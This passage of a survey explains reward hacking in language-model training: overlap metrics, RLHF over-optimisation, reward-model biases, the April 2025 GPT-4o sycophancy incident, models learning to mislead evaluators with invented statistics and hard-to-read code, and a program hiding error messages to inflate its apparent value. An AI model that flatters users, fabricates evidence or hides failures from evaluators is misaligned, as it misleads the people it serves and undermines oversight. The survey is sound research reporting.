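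The result depended partly on good references. When a very small model wrote them, BLEU agreed with users only 60.9% of the time, less often than the rule of picking the longer answer. BLEU also agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where people can write the same result in many ways. The method worked best on the prompts where the model's first attempts scored lowest. The Llama model also needed a round of imitation training before it could benefit from the method.

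These conditions help explain the difference from 2017. A capable model writes fluent drafts, so they differ mainly in content and format, and word overlap can detect some of those differences. Training was also short, with one pass through the 5,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues did not test whether BLEU remains a useful reward over much longer training, which usually exposes a weak proxy.

Follow-ups in 2026 have been less favourable. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 prompts. On the smaller model, training with BLEU as the reward gave an average score of 23.8, compared with 26.7 for plain imitation and 28.8 for a reward model. The order was the same on the larger model. They chose their prompts at random, which may have put BLEU at a disadvantage. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve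 LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, started with a model that had already imitated the references. Using ROUGE to choose between its answers raised its score on one test from 53.9 to 56.4, but using a language model to compare the answers with the same references raised it to 73.1. *LexReward* (2026) found that ROUGE improved the style of legal writing, but by less than a learned reward did. All three papers use overlap as the baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to make it perform as well as it could.

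Jiang and colleagues' method still uses references, but it mainly checks for important keywords in the right order and deducts points for repeating them. The smaller model averaged 31.1 when trained this way. When they rewarded only the percentage of keywords present, the model padded its answers to fit more in, and its average fell to 17.8.

### Conversation rules written by hand

A reference is less useful in open conversation, where many different replies may be good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to specify what makes a reply good. They started with a program trained to imitate film subtitles, which answered "I don't know" to almost anything because people say it often and it fits nearly every question. They then had two copies of an improved version talk to each other and rewarded each turn for three qualities.

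The reward for *ease of answering* uses a list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea":

r₁ = −average of [log P(dull reply | turn) ÷ length of the dull reply]

P is the probability that the imitation-trained program would give that reply. The reward is high when a turn makes all eight replies unlikely. A simple question does this very well, even if it contributes nothing. When asked for its full name, the program trained with this reward replied "What's yours?" Li and colleagues noticed that it tended to end its turns with a question.

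To encourage *new information*, they compared each turn with the same speaker's previous one:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

The program represents each turn as a list of numbers, h or h′, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Identical turns have a cosine of 1 and receive no reward. A cosine of 0.1 gives a reward of 2.3, and the reward grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, so a speaker could get large rewards by changing the subject every turn. The formula can also miss repetition that takes more than one turn to recur. In one simulated conversation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve", but neither copy said the same thing twice in a row.

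The reward for *coherence* asks how well a reply fits what came before:

r₃ = log P(reply | last two turns) ÷ length of the reply + log P(last turn | reply) ÷ length of the last turn

The first part favours replies to which the imitation-trained program assigns high probability, which can include bland ones. The second part is high if someone who saw only the reply could guess the message it answered. A program could score well on the second part by repeating the other speaker's words, and r₂ would not necessarily discourage this, because it compares speakers only with themselves.

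The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Combining the three blocks some tricks, since a random change of subject earns more for novelty but less for coherence. People who read pairs of five-turn conversations preferred the reward-trained program's in 72% of cases and the earlier version's in 12%. For single replies, the split was nearly even, at 40% to 36%. Conversations between two copies of the reward-trained program also lasted longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.4. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers counted a conversation as over when either copy gave one of eight dull replies, and the reward had trained the program to avoid prompting such replies. The judges only read what the program wrote, and nobody tested it in conversation with people. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written formula could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that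 rewards from people would be better.

### Predicting the next word

Imitation looks much harder to game. Usually, a program reads human text and, before each word, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its score for each word is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the person wrote. The scores for all the words add up to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole text.

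Let p(x) be how often people write the text x and q(x) the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected score, summing over all possible texts, is

Σ p(x) log q(x)

= Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

= −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the *entropy* of human text, which measures how unpredictable it is. The model can't change that. KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence between human text and the model. To see that it is never negative, note that log z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. Therefore

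−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [q(x) ÷ p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x) ÷ p(x) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

and both sides are equal only if q(x) = p(x) for every text. The expected score is therefore highest when the model matches human text exactly, and any departure lowers it.

The logarithm is essential here because a model rewarded for the plain probability would do best by putting all its confidence in the most common text. The logarithm also works better in practice, though probably for another reason. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on tasks with no checkable answer, rewarding a model for the log-probability of a reference answer did as well as ordinary imitation, while rewarding the plain probability brought no improvement. The plain probability of any long answer is so close to zero that the model has almost nothing to learn from.

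The score is also hard to game because people wrote the scored text beforehand, so the model cannot pad it, flatter its reader or steer the conversation. This protection weakens if the model's own output gets into its training text.

However, the score rewards matching what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose a program learns from recordings of shop greeters. When customers ask whether a coat is waterproof, 70% of the greeters truthfully say that it only withstands light rain, and 30% falsely say yes.

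| Model | Chance of the true answer | Expected log score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the greeters | 70% | −0.61 | 0 |
| Almost always truthful | 99% | −1.39 | 0.78 |
| Usually false | 30% | −0.95 | 0.34 |

The usually false model scores better than the truthful one because it is closer to the mixture of answers that people gave. If the objective is to inform customers, switching from the truthful model to the usually false one would raise the proxy and lower the true objective. So the log score is non-gameable only if the designer's goal is resemblance to human text, measured by KL divergence. Even then, an imperfect model may raise its score by getting better at punctuation while getting worse at something readers care about more.

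In practice, a developer also has only a sample of human text, and a model can raise its score on that sample by memorising it. Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a model to imitate reference answers written by another language model. On prompts from the training set, its answers shared more words with the references than those of their keyword-trained model did, but on new prompts this advantage disappeared and even reversed.

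These limits are milder than the failures in the rest of this section, because a model that matched its sources would not raise its score by making new mistakes.

### Why the most probable text is poor

A developer who has trained a good next-word predictor still has to decide how to generate text from it. Choosing the most probable text is a different objective from the one used in training, and it gives bad results. The most probable sequence can be unlike a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60.

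*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed the same effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When the most probable word was taken at every step, 74% of the passages ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times, compared with 0.3% of human texts. Each repetition made the next one more probable, so the model rarely left a loop once it had entered one. The generated text was also far more predictable than human writing. At a typical step, the model was in effect choosing from one or two words, compared with about twelve for human text.

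Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps moving from predictable words to less predictable ones that carry more information. Drawing each word at random according to GPT-2's probabilities avoided the loops but often produced nonsense, including an animal called an "umidauda". GPT-2 matched human text imperfectly, giving too much total probability to thousands of unsuitable words. The researchers therefore drew only from the smallest set of words that together had a 95% probability, which reduced the rate of loops to 0.4%, close to the human figure.

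The same mistake is possible in training. In next-word prediction, people write the text and the model being trained assigns the probabilities. If a designer instead has the model write the text and scores that text by the probability a fixed earlier version assigns to it, the model can raise its score by writing something predictable.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a small model to obey requirements that a computer can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Rewarding only these requirements made the answers short and cut their average quality from 4.0 to 2.2 out of 10. The researchers added a bonus for probable text, hoping to restore quality, but the answers grew from 152 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,677, mostly through repetition, and quality fell to 1.9.

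They got better results by rewarding probability only within a range. For each request, they recorded how probable the original model's answer was with and without the extra requirements. An answer earned the bonus only if its probability fell between those two values, and an answer above the range earned nothing at all. Quality returned to 4.0, and the model met the requirements 29% of the time, compared with 22% before training and 41% when the reward counted only the requirements.

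## Rewarding what a model of human preference predicts

Training a model to imitate people does little to make it write better than they do. But people can often recognise a better answer than the one they would have written, so a designer can show them pairs of answers and reward the ones they prefer. A single training run may need scores for hundreds of thousands of answers, and paying people for all of them would be expensive. Developers therefore collect a smaller number of comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores the rest. They call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

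### From comparisons to a reward

An early version for language models appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. It has four steps:

1. A language model learns to write summaries by imitating human ones.
2. People read a post with two summaries and choose the better one.
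3. A reward model learns to give each summary a number, r, so that the numbers predict people's choices.
4. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

The prediction in step 3 depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. With a three-point lead, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

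The reward in step 4 includes a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of step 1:

reward = r − β log [P_new(summary) ÷ P_old(summary)]

P_old is the probability that the imitation-trained model would write this summary, and P_new is the current model's probability. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.05 the summary loses 0.23 points. The penalty makes the model less likely to write the same few things every time. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its predictions are more reliable.

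Even the human choices are an unreliable standard. In the 2019 work, hired labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. After Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely, the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

### Predicted and real preference part ways

The method worked well at first. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate people. Some of the gain came from the longer summaries that models trained this way wrote. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 percentage points.

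To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues then trained models against an earlier version of it, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but people liked them less. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Optimizing for ROUGE, a word-overlap score, produced the same rise and fall in quality, but the peak came sooner and was much lower.

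Ordinary tests had shown little sign of this. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their largest reward model picked the correct version 97% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the model chose the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores higher on the proxy even on new prompts, so testing it on more prompts with the same reward model doesn't reveal the problem. One partial check is to split the human comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, then train the language model against one and score its outputs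 with the other. In a case Lambert describes, the second reward model's scores stopped matching the gains on the first after about 150,000 training samples. The check can't detect a mistake that is in both halves of the data.

### A model that stands in for people

Plotting the whole rise and fall takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

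They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so no further training takes place. The other way was reinforcement learning. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which has a gold score of 0. The fitted numbers α and β (a different β from the penalty's) depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much the first steps help, and β describes how quickly further steps undo the benefit. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

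For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Therefore

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

provided that ties are negligible. For best-of-64 this gives 4.1589 − 0.9844 = 3.1745 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and so d is 1.78. The next table works out the gold score for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

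| Answers per question (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β. Its height there is α²/4β, or 1.25 in this example. Best-of-64 already reaches 92% of that height. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, the gold score would return to zero only with about 200 billion answers per question.

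Reinforcement learning has no such limit. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation it could typically train to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so ten nats from one method are not equivalent to ten from the other. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

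In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model gave its highest score to "A sponge" out of ten tries, and to a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris out of a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 tries, the proxy's top answer was about potholes. The gold model rated it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model's ratings are rather odd too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment omits a second source of error, the gap between what a judge rewards and what people want.

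### Bigger reward models, more comparisons

Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

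A language model with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, neither large by current standards, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

The gold score depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

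They also considered why the gold score falls. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it only makes the true gain smaller than the proxy predicts. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, since training leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Rare, enormous errors

A penalty on KL divergence protects the designer only if it is large for extreme behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Stock-market returns are heavy-tailed, while errors that follow a bell curve are *light-tailed*.

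Suppose nearly all of a model's answers earn a reward close to zero, but it very occasionally writes a worthless answer that the reward model gives an enormous score. The model could raise its average reward by 10 by, for example, writing an answer that scores 1,000 points 1% of the time, or one that scores a million points 0.001% of the time. The KL divergence required depends on how likely the model originally was to write that answer.

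| Score of the freak answer | How often the model must write it | KL if its original chance was 1/t³ | KL if its original chance was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| t = 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The third column shows the heavy-tailed case. Its KL of 0.15 nats is less than the 0.19 nats that result from picking the better of two answers. If the freak answers are even rarer and score even higher, the model can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Its other answers need not change, so people get no more from it than before. In the light-tailed case, the KL never drops much below 10 nats, because answers with such high scores were extremely rare at the start.

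Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. But they say that V and X don't seem to be independent in practice. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, and length may also affect an answer's true value.

To see which case applies, they used two openly available reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random strings. The best text they found in a deliberate search for high scores was about 2 points above the average. It was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible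 texts, and later reward models may behave differently. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may never find them.

### A proxy as a correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with the goal in behaviour they have seen. They call a reward function a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive under a *base policy*, which in RLHF is the imitation-trained model. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy had.

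One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which some of the cars are self-driving. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as all the cars drive as people do. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking is narrower than over-optimisation. In the best-of-n example, raising the number of answers from 1,400 to 60,000 is over-optimisation, because the gold score falls from 1.25 to 1.16. It is not reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition, because 1.16 is still far better than the starting score of 0.

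From the definition they derive a lower bound. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The term χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the new policy has moved. For single answers, it is the sum of P_new² ÷ P_old over all answers, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.6 and training raises the proxy by 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ 0.6, or 0.17. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

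Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising the square root of χ² instead of KL. The two penalties differ greatly for the kind of answer that troubled Kwa and colleagues. In the heavy-tailed column above, χ² is about 100,000 for the first freak answer and 100 million for the second, while KL is tiny for both.

In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Having some penalty clearly mattered, but the advantage of χ² over KL is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence for changing the standard method. The researchers did not train on the true reward for comparison, because they found that a model could hack that too under enough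 optimization pressure.

### What current reward models pay for

Developers have known about the bias towards length since 2020, and some have overcorrected it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either of similar length or almost three times as long. An older model could hardly distinguish right from wrong answers of similar length, but often scored the correct answer higher when it was long. Several leading newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the length bias, did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above it.

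Given two wrong answers, all five models also gave a higher score to the one without a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When Fein and colleagues added such a phrase to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these rewards would encourage it to express certainty even when doubt is warranted.

Other features affect the scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and word overlap, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to apologies. This is only partly error, since people like some of these features too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human judges and found the smallest mismatch, about 15%, for structured answers.

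The RM-Bench test separates style from substance by presenting every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. A reward model that scores content does well on both, while one that relies on length or formatting does well only on the easy comparisons.

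In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent measurement of how such biases affect training. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against reward models built from each family, which supplied the proxy score, and used the average of two stronger reward models as the gold score. By the end, 41% to 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score. The gold score levelled off and hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

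Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented particulars in 97% to 100% of cases when asked about studies, laws or towns that do not exist. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. These models invented particulars in only 17% or 30% of cases, so testing only for fabrication would have made the training look successful. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, did not increase, because neither proxy gave extra reward for it.

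### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

Correcting one bias in a reward can shift the pressure to score well onto another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length while training a model with 3 billion parameters. The answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty.

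Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers won't reveal this, because the problem appears in new answers that the language model later learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester can't distinguish a real repair from a substitution by any score on a fixed collection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. The tester has to train a language model on the corrected reward and then measure several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had worked.

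Another common repair is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for averaging them. The closer the proxy is to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the more of the gain in proxy reward carries over to the true reward, and an average can be closer than a single model. But averaging cancels only the errors on which the members differ. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles do better when their members were pretrained separately, but still fail where every member makes the same mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average score from four different language models kept rising while the trained model's accuracy in mathematics fell.

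Wang and colleagues tried both fixes. Judges preferred their ordinary RLHF model to the starting model 67% of the time. That rate fell to 60% with a length penalty and to 61% when the reward was the lower of two proxies' scores.

Collecting fresh comparisons has worked better. After some training, the developer collects new comparisons on the model's latest answers, so that the next reward model is trained on answers that exploited the last one's errors. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds instead of one, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. The second round would add 0.69βd, and the fourth only 0.29βd.

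Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a large reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score from this large model collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive, though some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement had come by the third. The best approach was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart each round from the original imitation-trained model. Restarting helped because a model that had over-optimised was hard to correct. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least when the reward models were small.

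Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods degrade in a similar way when training moves the language model far enough from its starting point.

More data also helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With best-of-64, the unsupported share of the proxy gain was 42% when the reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. They also tried spot checks during training, replacing the proxy score of some randomly chosen answers with the gold score and penalizing those the proxy had overrated. Checking 20% of answers with a mild penalty raised the judges' preference from 67% to 71%. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large made almost no difference. In a real system, people would have to do the checking, and a model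 can learn to win their approval too.

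## Rewarding approval: flattery and convincing wrong answers

Even if people scored every answer themselves, removing the need for a reward model and the errors it introduces, their approval would still be a proxy. The customer whose coat will leak in November pressed the green button sincerely, and a program trained on such presses would learn to get more of them. It could do this through *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, or by making wrong answers harder to recognise.

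### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly on these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rewards its models for several things at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added the ratings as an extra reward signal, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The post doesn't report how much each change contributed.

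OpenAI had little warning from its tests before release. Scores on fixed sets of prompts looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded.

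The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, blaming the behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback.

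OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials went well. For GPT-5, released that August, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early use, sycophancy fell by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paying users. These figures may overstate the improvement if the tests scored answers much as the training did. By October, OpenAI had also built a test set for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

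### How much people prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons to find out whether people reward flattery. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user.

| Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
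|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed equally. Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people often like agreement with something true. The collections differed most when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The choice of raters and their instructions therefore seems to matter a good deal.

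Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so they can't say how much sycophancy a gap of this size would produce. A small gap may be enough to produce it, because training keeps favouring whatever scores slightly better. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a sign of this in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. He asked the model about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat, and sometimes added a preference, such as "I've settled on Luna". Stating a preference raised the model's rate of agreement by 19 percentage points before it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and by 42 points afterwards.

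### Learning to convince evaluators

Flattery works best when the user has already stated an opinion. A model can also use a convincing wrong answer to win approval from an evaluator who only wants to know whether the answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer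 came from the model before or after reward training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from votes on chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because the students mostly wrote simple tests, and the rule predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

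| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely increased in any of the three cases. The evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5% in the first row, which is worse than tossing a coin. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

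Before reward training, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more believable, and the model's arguments were no longer self-contradictory. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

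The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually look for. For one problem, its tangled program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program was also wrong but passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the error easy to find. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they had not become careless.

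Spot checks by developers may miss this kind of failure, since developers can be persuaded in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models.

The time limits probably made the results worse. Reading 5,000 tokens usually takes about a quarter of an hour, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Still, people who rate a chatbot's answer often spend less than three minutes on it. The models are small by current standards, so the experiment can't show how a much more capable model would divide its effort between getting answers right and making them convincing.

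### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a careful evaluator may lack the information needed to judge an answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training in this situation mathematically. In its model, a program acts, and the evaluator sees only a record of what happened. The evaluator forms a belief about what events produced the record, then scores the record by the average value of those events under that belief. A policy therefore has a true value and an apparent value, and training increases the apparent one.

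One of their examples is a program that installs software. It earns 1 point for installing the first package. It can then try a second, earning 10 more points if the installation works and losing 5 if it fails. The program can also hide any error message, but then it loses 6 points for a failure instead of 5. The record of a hidden failure looks exactly as if the program had stopped after the first package.

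Suppose the second installation has a 50% chance of working, and an evaluator who sees this ambiguous record thinks it has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. The evaluator scores the record −2, halfway between 1 (the program stopped) and −5 (it hid a failure).

| What the program does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first package | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries the second and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
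| Tries the second and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Reporting errors is best, but training selects the policy that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. To define it, they first measure how far the evaluator overestimates each outcome:

overestimation = the larger of 0 and (apparent value − true value)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy. In half of all runs, the program hides a failure and the evaluator overestimates the result by 3 points, so average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5.

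A suspicious evaluator creates a different problem. Suppose the second installation has a 10% chance of working, and the evaluator is 90% sure that there was a failure behind the ambiguous record.

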